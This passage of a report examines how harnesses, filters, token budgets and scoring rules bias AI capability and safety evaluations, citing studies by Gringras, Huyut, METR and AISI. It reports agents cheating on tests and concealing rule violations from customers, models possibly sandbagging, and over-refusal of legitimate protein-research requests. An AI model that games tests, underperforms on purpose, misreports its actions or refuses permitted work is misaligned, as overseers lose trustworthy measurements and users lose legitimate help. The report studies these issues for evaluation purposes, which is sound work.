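The 95% margin is 1.96 × 5.8, or about 11 points, so the model's average score across reasonable setups probably lies between 54% and 76%. An evaluator who counted only sampling error would report 59% to 71%. That range is correct for the exact system tested, but too narrow for the model in general.

Five points is a plausible value for coding agents, though it may be too low. Bulut predicted the scores of held-out model-harness pairs from each model's results in other harnesses and each harness's results with other models. The predictions missed by an average of 4.1 points on Terminal-Bench and 7.4 on SWE-bench Verified, which correspond to standard deviations of about 5 and 9 points if the errors are normally distributed. Noise and imprecise estimates of the effects caused some of this error, but the predictions also used information about the harness that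 an evaluator with only one harness would lack. Gaps as large as those Starace found on GAIA would require a wider margin.

The calculation assumes that the 5 points are a standard deviation, not the gap between the best and worst setups. If an evaluator tries two harnesses and their scores differ by 5 points, the standard deviation is only about 3.5. The standard deviation must also exclude sampling error, or the formula will count that error twice. Finally, the calculation assumes that the tested setup resembles a random choice from the setups the reader cares about, and that errors are equally likely to raise or lower the score. Lost answers and rejected tool calls mostly lower it, so when such faults are likely, the true score may lie above the middle of the range.

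Testing more tasks reduces only the sampling error. The table compares ways to spend a larger budget, assuming the same 5-point standard deviation.

| Test | Attempts | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 250 tasks in one setup | 250 | ±11.4 points |
| 1,000 tasks in one setup | 1,000 | ±10.2 points |
| Unlimited tasks in one setup | unlimited | ±9.8 points |
| The same 250 tasks in four setups | 1,000 | ±7.7 points |

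Hardy and colleagues found the same limit when they estimated how reliably agent benchmarks rank models. On their scale, 1 means that every difference between models would persist with new tasks and harnesses, and 0 means that none would. Rankings of fixed model-harness pairs scored between 0.94 and 0.99, but rankings of the models themselves scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

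Four setups are too few to measure the spread between setups well. If an evaluator calculates a standard deviation of 5 points from four setups, the true value could be anywhere from about 3 to 19 points. Comparing the result with larger published studies of similar tasks is safer than relying on the four scores alone.

When an evaluator compares two models in the same harness, any advantage the harness gives to both models cancels out, so the comparison needs a smaller allowance for the setup. That allowance still has to cover the interaction between model and harness, which is how much more the harness helps one model than the other. In the invented example at the start of this section, an evaluator who used only harness 1 would correctly report that model A led by 10 points in that harness, but would be wrong to conclude that A is better in general.

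## Do safety scores hold when a model is placed inside a larger system?

Most of the tests described so far measure capability, such as whether a model can repair a program or find a fact. Evaluators also test conduct, including whether a model relies on stereotypes, tells users what they want to hear, or helps with harmful requests. A higher score on these tests means a safer model. Evaluators usually send the questions directly to the model, one per request, although many companies deploy models inside harnesses and behind filters.

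Harnesses have had little effect on average safety scores when they show the model the whole question, but they can lower those scores considerably when they hide part of it. On single tests, some models' scores have risen or fallen by more than 15 points.

### Six models in four configurations

The most detailed evidence comes from *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a pre-registered study by David Gringras of Harvard University, which he revised in October 2026. He tested one model each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.6), OpenAI (GPT-5.2), Google (Gemini 3 Pro), Meta (Llama 4 Maverick), DeepSeek (V3.2) and Mistral (Large 2), and scored 60,112 responses. The questions came from BBQ (stereotypes), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), a set of opinion questions that measure sycophancy, and a mix of harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful. Each model answered in four configurations:

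- direct API, a single request with no harness
- ReAct, in which the model could use a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the prompt's own text
- multi-agent, in which a second copy of the model criticized the answer and the first copy could revise it once
- map-reduce, in which the model split the question into sub-questions, answered each in a separate request and combined the results

| Configuration | All tests | Change from direct API, in points (95% interval) | TruthfulQA | Sycophancy |
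|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct API | 75.9% | – | 83.5% | 33.8% |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) | 84.4% | 34.1% |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) | 87.6% | 36.0% |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) | 64.2% | 34.2% |

Before collecting data, Gringras chose 2 points as the smallest difference that might affect a decision to deploy a model. The ReAct and multi-agent setups had average effects within that margin. Map-reduce produced about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

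The ReAct result is little evidence about agents that browse the web or handle files, because the model called a tool in only 3,517 of 14,441 ReAct responses. The other responses, about three-quarters of the total, each came from a single request with a longer prompt.

The multi-agent average combines gains and losses. The critic raised the TruthfulQA score by 4.1 points, but accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions whose passage contained the answer. In a separate experiment, strict instructions to check for bias made models say more often that such questions had no clear answer. BBQ marks both that reply and a stereotyped answer as wrong, although they do different kinds of harm.

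Gringras built his test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested. Excluding Opus, the map-reduce loss was still 5.6 points. He also discarded 2,000 sycophancy responses because Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered instead of Gemini 3 Pro, so the study has no sycophancy results for Gemini.

### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Suppose a passage mentions a young man and an old man at a ticket machine, and a question asks which of them found it confusing. The passage does not say, so the correct option is "cannot be determined". A model that splits up this question might write the sub-question "Why do older people find ticket machines confusing?" The next request contains only that sub-question, and the model lists several reasons. The final request adds those reasons to the original question and its options, and the model picks the old man.

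This example is invented, but answer options often disappeared in the study too. Gringras recorded the requests for 150 map-reduce runs. The text to be split contained answer options in 75 runs, but only 8 of the 423 requests for sub-questions contained them. On BBQ questions with no clear answer, DeepSeek V3.2 made a stereotyped choice 2.7% of the time through the direct API and 28.9% with map-reduce.

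Gringras then added the options to every sub-question, with an instruction to consider them. The table shows how many of 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions each model got right.

| Model | Direct API | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
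| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The missing options seem to explain most of the loss for three models, but none of it for Llama 4. The extra instruction may have helped too, so these percentages are approximate. They also describe only one version of map-reduce. LangChain, a widely used library for building agents, has a version that includes the original question in every request. On the same 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek lost 4 points with LangChain's version and 28 with Gringras's.

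A company that deploys this kind of harness would get the extra stereotyped answers, so the lower score is correct for its system. But that score is poor evidence that the model's weights are more biased than the direct test suggested.

### Question format and marking

Removing the answer options can change a score even without a harness. Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form.

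| Test | Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Models looked safer but less knowledgeable when the multiple-choice options were removed. One possible reason they looked safer is that a multiple-choice sycophancy question includes the flattering answer as an option. But the marking also changed, because software read the letter in multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open-ended ones. A lenient judge would also raise the open-ended safety scores. The differences of 5 to 20 points on the three conduct tests therefore reflect both format and marking.

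Gringras also reports that the question format changed which model did best on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 led with multiple-choice options (57.1%, against 42.1% for Opus 4.6), and Opus led without them (75.0% against 60.0%). This reversal may depend on the 70 questions he used, because Opus also led in the multiple-choice format on the main study's much larger set of sycophancy questions (49.0% against 42.5% through the direct API).

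Scoring errors can be larger than any of these effects. When Gringras tested some commercial agent frameworks, his software searched each reply for a single capital letter, so it sometimes recorded the pronoun "I" in replies such as "I can determine that" as the model's answer. Two frameworks appeared to differ by 48 points on the questions about AI, but the gap fell to 15 points after he fixed the error.

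How unreadable answers are scored also affects the result. In the main study, Gringras counted a multiple-choice reply as unsafe if it had no recognizable answer. Of Opus's map-reduce replies, 5.7% had none, and excluding unreadable replies reduces Opus's loss on these tests from 14.7 to 10.7 points.

### Opposite changes behind one average

On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce raised the average score by only 0.4 points. But Opus 4.6's score fell from 49.0% to 32.2% and Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%, so an evaluator who knew only the average would have misjudged the effect on both models.

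Part of this may be because splitting the question hid the user's views from Llama more often than from Opus. Each sycophancy question includes a description of the user, and Gringras searched the sub-questions for mentions of the user's politics, values or opinions. Opus repeated such details for about half the questions and Llama for about a quarter. Opus resisted the user 18.7% of the time when it repeated them and 46.0% when it didn't. Llama resisted 12.4% of the time when it repeated them, about as rarely as through the direct API, and 35.8% when it didn't. But the models chose what to repeat, so the two groups of questions may differ in other ways. Llama's higher score is also not clear evidence of better judgment, since a model picking at random between two options would resist the user half the time.

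The harness accounted for 0.5% of the variance in Gringras's study, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. A harness can have a share this small and still make one more answer in 14 unsafe, because the variance is calculated across individual answers, each scored as 1 (safe) or 0 (unsafe), and most of it comes from differences between questions. The average share of safe answers was about 73.7%, which gives a total variance of 0.737 × 0.263, or about 0.194. The averages of the four configurations (75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%) have a variance of about 0.0009, less than half a percent of the total.

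The benchmark's larger share mainly reflects differences in difficulty between the tests. Through the direct API, models passed 90.8% of the BBQ questions and 33.8% of the sycophancy questions. The harness can matter far more for a particular model and test than it does on average. DeepSeek's TruthfulQA scores differed by 47.5 points between its best and worst configurations.

### Banking rules in five harnesses

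Gringras's tests consist of questions and answers, but an agent can also break a rule through its actions. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) uses a simulated bank whose rules paraphrase European Union law on matters such as refunds, consumer credit and money laundering. Each of four open-weight models handled 156 customer cases in each of five harnesses, for a total of 3,120 conversations. A case counted as correct if the agent did everything required and nothing forbidden. Software marked the cases from a log of the agent's actions and messages.

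In the pipeline harness, ordinary software first looked up the customer's records, and the model then made one structured decision. In the tool loop, the model had the bank's manual in its prompt and called tools one at a time. The other three harnesses modified that loop. One made the model search for the relevant sections of the manual, one added 80 harmless entries of customer history, and one had a second copy of the model approve or block each action and message.

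| Model | Pipeline | Tool loop | Manual by search | Long history | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.5% | 84.6% | 89.7% | 85.9% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 91.7% | 89.7% | 82.1% | 88.5% | 93.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 93.6% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 92.3% |
| All models | 90.5% | 88.8% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 92.1% |

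The averages for the five harnesses differ by only 4.8 points, but the order of the models changes. Qwen was first with a reviewer and last when it had to search the manual. Its first place is uncertain because it beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by only one case out of 156. Its drop from 93.6% to 82.1%, a loss of 18 cases, is better supported and remained statistically significant after Huyut corrected for multiple comparisons.

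The 95% intervals for Qwen's worst and best scores (75% to 87% and 89% to 96%) do not overlap, but most of the others overlap widely. A test of whether harnesses affect some models more than others gave a p-value of 0.07, meaning that differences this large would occur about 7% of the time if every model responded to the harnesses the same way. The changes in rank are a reason to distrust a ranking from one harness, but they do not show which model suits which harness.

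In Huyut's bank test, the reviewer reduced violations from 9.6% to 6.4% of cases without making the agents refuse more permitted requests, whereas Gringras's critic made models overcautious on BBQ. The bank's reviewer had a written manual to check against, which may have helped. It could not correct a mistake it shared with the agent, such as miscounting the days a customer had to withdraw from a loan. Agents handled 67% of those cases correctly with or without a reviewer. Huyut had switched off the models' reasoning, so they might count days better in normal use.

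A first version of the test was too easy to reveal differences between harnesses. It used a shorter manual and gave the number of elapsed days, and every harness scored at least 97%. An evaluator who ran only that version would have concluded that the harness made no difference to compliance.

Scoring only the conversations would also have given the wrong result in many cases. In 26% of violations, the agent told the customer that it had not done what it had just done, and a scorer that saw only that message would have recorded a correct refusal. Huyut identified these messages using two language models and a human check, and treats the figure as exploratory.

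### Refusals by the model and by a filter

When a chatbot declines a harmful request, the refusal may come from the model's training or from a filter, a separate program at the endpoint that blocks the request or the reply. Users get no help either way, but someone who downloads or steals the model's weights does not get the filter, and a company can change the filter without changing the model. A filter may also cover one access route and not another, which was the basis of Anthropic's objection in the dispute over voting information.

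Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *RefusalBench*, which compared 19 models on 141 requests about protein design. The requests came in sets of three that described the same kind of task for an ordinary human protein, one linked to a dangerous pathogen, and one from the most tightly controlled toxins and organisms. The table shows how often some of the models refused.

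| Model | Ordinary protein | Pathogen protein | Tightly controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% |

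A high refusal rate alone does not make a model safer. Kimi K2.6 refused the most requests overall, but at nearly the same rate for ordinary and controlled proteins. Grok 4.20 refused far more often when the protein was controlled. Even the riskiest requests described legitimate research, so refusing them was not always the right response.

Weidener and colleagues argue that the Claude results reflect Anthropic's whole access route, not the weights alone. They note that 99.8% of the Claude refusals received the same reason code, "safety policy". That alone is weak evidence, because refusals from a model trained to cite a policy would receive the same code. The results on a separate set of 15 plainly harmful requests are stronger evidence. All four Claude models refused every time, and each refusal came back marked as filtered content.

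The similar rates for three of the Claude models also suggest a shared filter. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 gave different results in only 6 of 703 matched attempts, even at a temperature of 0.7. If the refusals had come from the models themselves, the results would probably have differed more often. If a filter caused most of the refusals, the jump in refusals of ordinary requests with Opus 4.7, from 33% to 77%, might come from a stricter filter rather than new training.

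The marking rule can also hide faults here. Weidener and colleagues counted an empty reply to any of the 15 harmful requests as a refusal, so a lost answer would have made a model look safer. Gringras avoided this problem by leaving empty replies out of his analysis.

### What a safety ranking compares

The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), launched on December 1, combines five tests of harmful and harmless requests. Each score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on the refusals. Because harmless requests count too, a model can't come first by refusing everything.

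Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own endpoints, including any filters there, and runs open-weight models locally without filters. This unequal treatment suits its aim of simulating what a motivated person could get from each model, because an attacker has to get past a closed model's filters but can run an open-weight model without them.

Suppose a closed model and an open-weight model would each refuse 80 of 100 harmful requests on their own. If a filter on the closed model's endpoint blocks 15 of the other 20, a test would count 95 refusals for the closed model and 80 for the open one. That ranking would correctly describe the protection an attacker meets, but it wouldn't show which company trained its model better. If the filter also blocked harmless requests, the closed model could lose part of its lead on a test that penalizes this.

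The local test results also don't apply to every hosted copy of an open-weight model. A hosting company may add its own filter, which would raise the refusal rate. Hosted copies can also differ in accuracy. *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) found 24 of 103 endpoints less accurate than Artificial Analysis' own local copies, though it did not test refusals.

Combining several conduct tests into one score adds further uncertainty. Gringras estimated how well an average of his four tests would rank models if someone changed the tests and harnesses. On a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect), the estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to show whether the average would rank models well. Artificial Analysis' five tests all concern refusals, so their results may be more consistent with one another than those from tests of stereotypes, misconceptions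 and flattery.

Small gaps between models are the least reliable part of such rankings. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, used scores from Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark. Six models scored between 0.93 and 0.99 on BBQ, a range about as large as the 4.8-point difference between Gringras's two question formats. On HarmBench, which tests how models respond to harmful requests, the same models scored between 0.40 and 0.98. A change of question format is unlikely to explain a gap that large, though filters at some endpoints could explain part of it.

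## Do outside evaluations understate dangerous capabilities?

A low score on a test of a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a company's network, is reassuring only if the test setup didn't hold the model back. Most of the faults described so far lower capability scores, and a small token budget can lower them greatly, especially for new models. But cheating, leaked answers and easy test conditions raise scores, so evaluators cannot assume that a model's true capability is always higher than measured.

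### Why faults mostly lower the score

If an agent really gets into a test network, the model can do it at least some of the time. If the agent fails, the model may lack the skill, but the provider may also have cut off its answer, the parser may have thrown away a correct tool call, or the agent may have run out of tokens. These faults can't give a model a skill it lacks, so they turn successes into failures and almost never the reverse.

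A model would also score lower if it deliberately underperformed, which is known as sandbagging. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it searched 81 transcripts of the model's reasoning for signs of sandbagging and found none. METR thought sandbagging was unlikely but called its evidence weak, partly because the model could probably recognize that it was taking a METR test.

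The argument works only if the recorded successes are genuine. Suppose a model can do a share p of the tasks, faults spoil a share f of those successes, and the scorer wrongly accepts a share g of the failures. The measured score is then

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g.

If a test records 20% of successes as failures and 2% of failures as successes, a model that can do 60% of the tasks scores 48.8%, about 11 points too low. A model that can do only 5% of them scores 5.9%, which is slightly too high, because it has few successes to lose and many failures that can be miscounted. The argument that errors only understate capability is therefore weakest for abilities that models are just beginning to show, which are often the ones evaluators most want to detect. When few successes are recorded, though, an evaluator can read them all and reject the false ones, which brings the rate of false successes close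 to zero.

### Errors that raise the score

Cheating and leaked answers, such as the published repairs that some agents downloaded, raise scores without any gain in programming ability. METR measured errors in both directions when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and reviewers confirmed 14. Counting those 14 runs as failures cut the time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. METR also read many failed runs and found seven tasks that were broken or unclear. Leaving those tasks out raised the final estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

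An evaluator who made neither correction would have published an estimate of about 3 hours 48 minutes, instead of the 3 hours 28 minutes obtained with both. The two errors nearly canceled out, leaving the uncorrected figure slightly too high, but the difference is tiny compared with the 95% confidence interval of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR also expected that more broken tasks remained, and it had searched for them only among failures, which can only raise the estimate. Cheating can change an estimate far more than it did here, as METR's widely differing estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

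Statistical methods can also overstate capability. METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the length of the task, then reports the length at which that chance is 50%, called the 50% time horizon. Until March 2026, its fitting method made these curves slightly too shallow. METR (2026) found that this had raised the time horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. A strong model succeeds on most of the available tasks, so its curve falls to 50% near or beyond the length of the longest ones, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a greater length.

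METR's estimates of human working time probably lengthen time horizons too. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that the people METR pays to attempt the tasks are new to the material, so they take longer than someone who does similar work every day. But METR leaves out failed human attempts, and counting them would lengthen some estimates. According to METR (2026), different conventions for human times could change a time horizon by a factor of more than 1.25.

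Training on similar tasks is harder to detect. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer could lengthen its model's time horizon by training on cybersecurity contests, because these made up most of the few METR tasks that take people two to four hours. The model would get better at such contests, but readers would wrongly conclude that it had improved as much at other work. The essay does not show that any developer has done this.

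### What larger token budgets reveal

The best evidence that evaluations understate dangerous capabilities comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports how scores changed as agents were allowed more tokens, up to 50 million on each of the institute's private cybersecurity tasks. The security company Irregular ran a similar experiment on its own tasks with up to 1,000 turns. Both organizations condensed older messages so that agents could continue after filling their context windows. The most recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed.

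Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, at about 5.4 points each. If the pattern held, the model would score about 17% with 10 million tokens and 35% with 100 million. Going from 30% to 35% would require another 50 million tokens per attempt, as many as it took to reach 30%.

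In the experiment, agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. That would be about six tasks in a suite of 71, the size AISI used in later work. AISI considers its samples large enough to show that success rises with budget, but too small to give precise success rates.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended this work to five public benchmarks. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models in the same simple harness, with five attempts at each task under each condition. The table compares each benchmark's usual budget with the larger budget they allowed. Where published budgets vary, the table uses the highest.

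| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

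Token budgets can still matter on the two software benchmarks, even though the gains there were small. Some evaluators already use large budgets for these tests, so little was left to gain. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%, but does not specify whether this is in percentage points or a relative increase. The FrontierMath gain is less certain than it looks, because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems, so each is worth 8.3 points.

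Their scoring was also generous. An agent could submit up to 999 answers to one task, and the attempt counted as a success if any answer was correct, even if the agent later replaced it with a wrong one, so a score can never fall as the budget grows. In half the attempts, the agent also received feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it.

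Whether such feedback is realistic depends on the capability being tested. A person or an agent breaking into a computer can see whether the attack worked. Someone who asks a model how to grow a virus may not find out for weeks whether the answer was right. Results from tests with feedback are therefore a better guide to hacking risks than to biological ones.

### Larger gains for newer models

Newer models used the extra tokens better. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in McFadyen and colleagues' study stopped improving at smaller token budgets, while later ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. Newer models gained mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, and they did not always need fewer tokens.

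A fixed token budget can therefore make progress look slower than it is. AISI calculates a time horizon for cybersecurity, which is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened this horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. In February 2026, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. A 60% faster rate would, for example, shorten that to 2.9 months, and time horizons would grow about 17-fold in a year instead of 6-fold.

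These figures are less solid than the finding that success rises with budget. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts the longest task in the suite at about 12 hours for an expert, so a 14-hour horizon extrapolates the fitted curve beyond the data. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under a 2.5-million-token limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. With so few failures left, many different curves could fit the data.

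AISI uses a 2.5-million-token limit for its published trend, although it knows the limit understates what models can do. A constant limit makes old and new models comparable, and without one the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. This is a sensible way to measure change over time, but it gives a poor estimate of the most a model can do.

### Why a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first

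Agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. AISI compared human working time with token use on 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, using the successful attempt with the fewest tokens for each. Token use rose with human working time to the power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes people twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

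Suppose an agent needs 1 million tokens to do an hour of human work. With a limit of 2.5 million, it can finish a one-hour task even if it wastes half its tokens, but a two-hour task leaves little room for mistakes, and an eight-hour task is impossible however skilled the model is. The evaluator records a failure both for an agent that was lost and for one that was a third of the way through a good solution. Because time horizons depend on the task length at which failures begin to outnumber successes, a tight limit can determine the horizon.

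The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small company network, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million for each hour an expert would need. With a limit of 10 million tokens, no model would have completed it.

AISI also offers a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These numbers rise faster than the relationship AISI fitted to its data. Even with an exponent of 1, an hour-long task would take only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, compared with about a thousand times under the rule of thumb. AISI also warns that individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, so it can't give the exact budget for a particular test.

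### Where more tokens did not help

More tokens help only if the agent can do something useful with them. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. The questions involve no tools, so a model that lacks a medical fact cannot look it up. On several benchmarks, most failed attempts ended because the model kept submitting much the same answer, long before the budget ran out. When agents received no feedback, 92% to 100% of attempts at FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended this way. On Terminal-Bench, 66% did, and the rest ran out of tokens.

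*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents plateau when they keep working on the same attempt. The study covered ten leading models but, unlike AISI's experiments, did not use methods that condense earlier messages. The two findings are compatible, because an agent may gain little from extra tokens if its context window is already full and its harness cannot condense the history.

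The effect also varies between companies' models. *Proof of Time* (2026), a test of how well agents judge scientific ideas, raised the message limit from 15 to 50. Most models improved considerably, but Claude models gained the most and GPT models tended to level off earlier. The lower limit would therefore have understated Claude's abilities more than GPT's, and an evaluator who used it to compare the companies' models could have misjudged the gap between them.

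Some tests may not need a huge token budget. On software tasks, METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had used in any evaluation, but found only modest gains beyond 5 million. METR set the limit that high partly because OpenAI's Responses API cannot return several alternative replies to one request, so its harness used more tokens for each action. The same token budget can therefore allow fewer actions through one API than through another.

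### How METR interprets a time horizon

A time horizon understates what a model can do on METR's tasks if a better harness, a larger budget or longer tasks would have produced a higher figure. The clearest case is an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for it, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the evaluator can't tell how far beyond them its limit lies.

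For less capable models, METR tries to show that the true figure is not much higher than the measured one. It first runs the model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. For an open-weight model, it also looks for a provider that runs the model correctly and reliably. The model then attempts each task in a separate, larger set six times, for about 1,000 attempts in all, and METR checks these attempts for cheating and for signs that the token budget was too small.

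To check whether the token budget was large enough, METR recalculates the time horizon as if it had stopped every attempt earlier, say at 1 million tokens, then 2 million, and counts unfinished attempts as failures. The limit was too low if the horizon is still rising steeply near it, whereas more tokens would probably have changed little if the horizon has leveled off. For some models, the score jumps at the end because the harness reminds the agent to submit its work when tokens are about to run out. Those agents had work worth submitting but had not stopped by themselves, so the jump doesn't mean they needed more tokens.

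METR also checked whether its tasks were hard enough for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A hypothetical agent that matched the best agent METR had tested on each task would have had a time horizon of about 10 hours, or more than 15 without the broken tasks. The suite could therefore have measured a model much better than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. METR also asked OpenAI to confirm that OpenAI had not suppressed relevant abilities and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR could not verify the answers, so its conclusion partly depends on OpenAI's word.

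For real-world work, METR interprets the number the opposite way, as a rough upper bound. Its tasks are self-contained, have clear goals and can be scored by software, whereas real work usually depends on background knowledge and other people. In METR's experience, agents rarely do as well in practice as on benchmarks. Agents that could solve many hour-long programming tasks still made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. Time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks.

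Both interpretations can be true, since a model may be able to do harder benchmark tasks than METR has measured and still be less useful than the benchmark suggests. But the argument that real tasks are harder than benchmarks works better for ordinary jobs, where a worker has to do whatever comes up, than for crime, where the attacker picks the target. An agent that would fail against most companies can still do a great deal of damage to the least protected ones. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report to the US Congress by its audit office, describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in February 2026 and compromised devices protected only by weak passwords.

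### A network test that favored the attacker

Some evaluations give a model conditions that a real attacker would rarely have. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported the results of the institute's hardest network test so far. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, it has strong protections and no planted way in. The agent had to gain administrative control of the research systems without human help.

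In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Based on its 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate in this setup is probably at least 74%. GPT-6 Astra's result is harder to interpret because excluding unfinished runs can raise the success rate if the difficult runs are the ones that don't finish.

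The result also shows how token budgets affect scores. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. A limit of 50 million tokens, unusually high at the start of the year, would have turned at least half of its successes into failures, and a limit of 2.5 million might well have reduced its score to zero.

But several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them from AISI's technical report:

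- OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off.
- Automated protection ran on the network, but no person or AI system responded to intrusions.
- AISI had switched off one security feature because it did not work well on simulated machines.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onward.
- A mistake in the network's configuration gave the agents better starting access than AISI had intended.

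The configuration mistake let the agents skip part of the planned challenge, so the runs do not show whether the agents would have completed the network as AISI designed it. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and never succeeded, so the mistake alone did not make the test easy. The error therefore casts more doubt on the 100% success rate than on the large difference between the old and new models.

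The lack of a response team may matter more. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, which would give alert defenders time to notice something and disconnect the affected machines. The test did not measure how often they would succeed. They might react too late, particularly at night or in a company without a security team, and the fastest run took only 5 hours 18 minutes.

AISI also says that changes such as a better harness, a larger budget and a person guiding the agent could have improved the results. The test network was small and had no real users, forgotten old systems or cloud services, which can make a real network easier or harder to attack. The test therefore gives a lower bound on what the models could do in this network, but it may overstate how often they would succeed in a defended one.

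Earlier AISI results had some of the same limits. The Last Ones has no defenders, and the agent starts with access to the network. AISI reported in April 2026 that a version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. A newer version later succeeded in 6 of 10. That difference could be due to chance, but the newer version also completed a second network that no model had completed before. An evaluator who tests an early version may therefore understate the danger of the version customers eventually get.

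### Biased scores and wrong risk judgments

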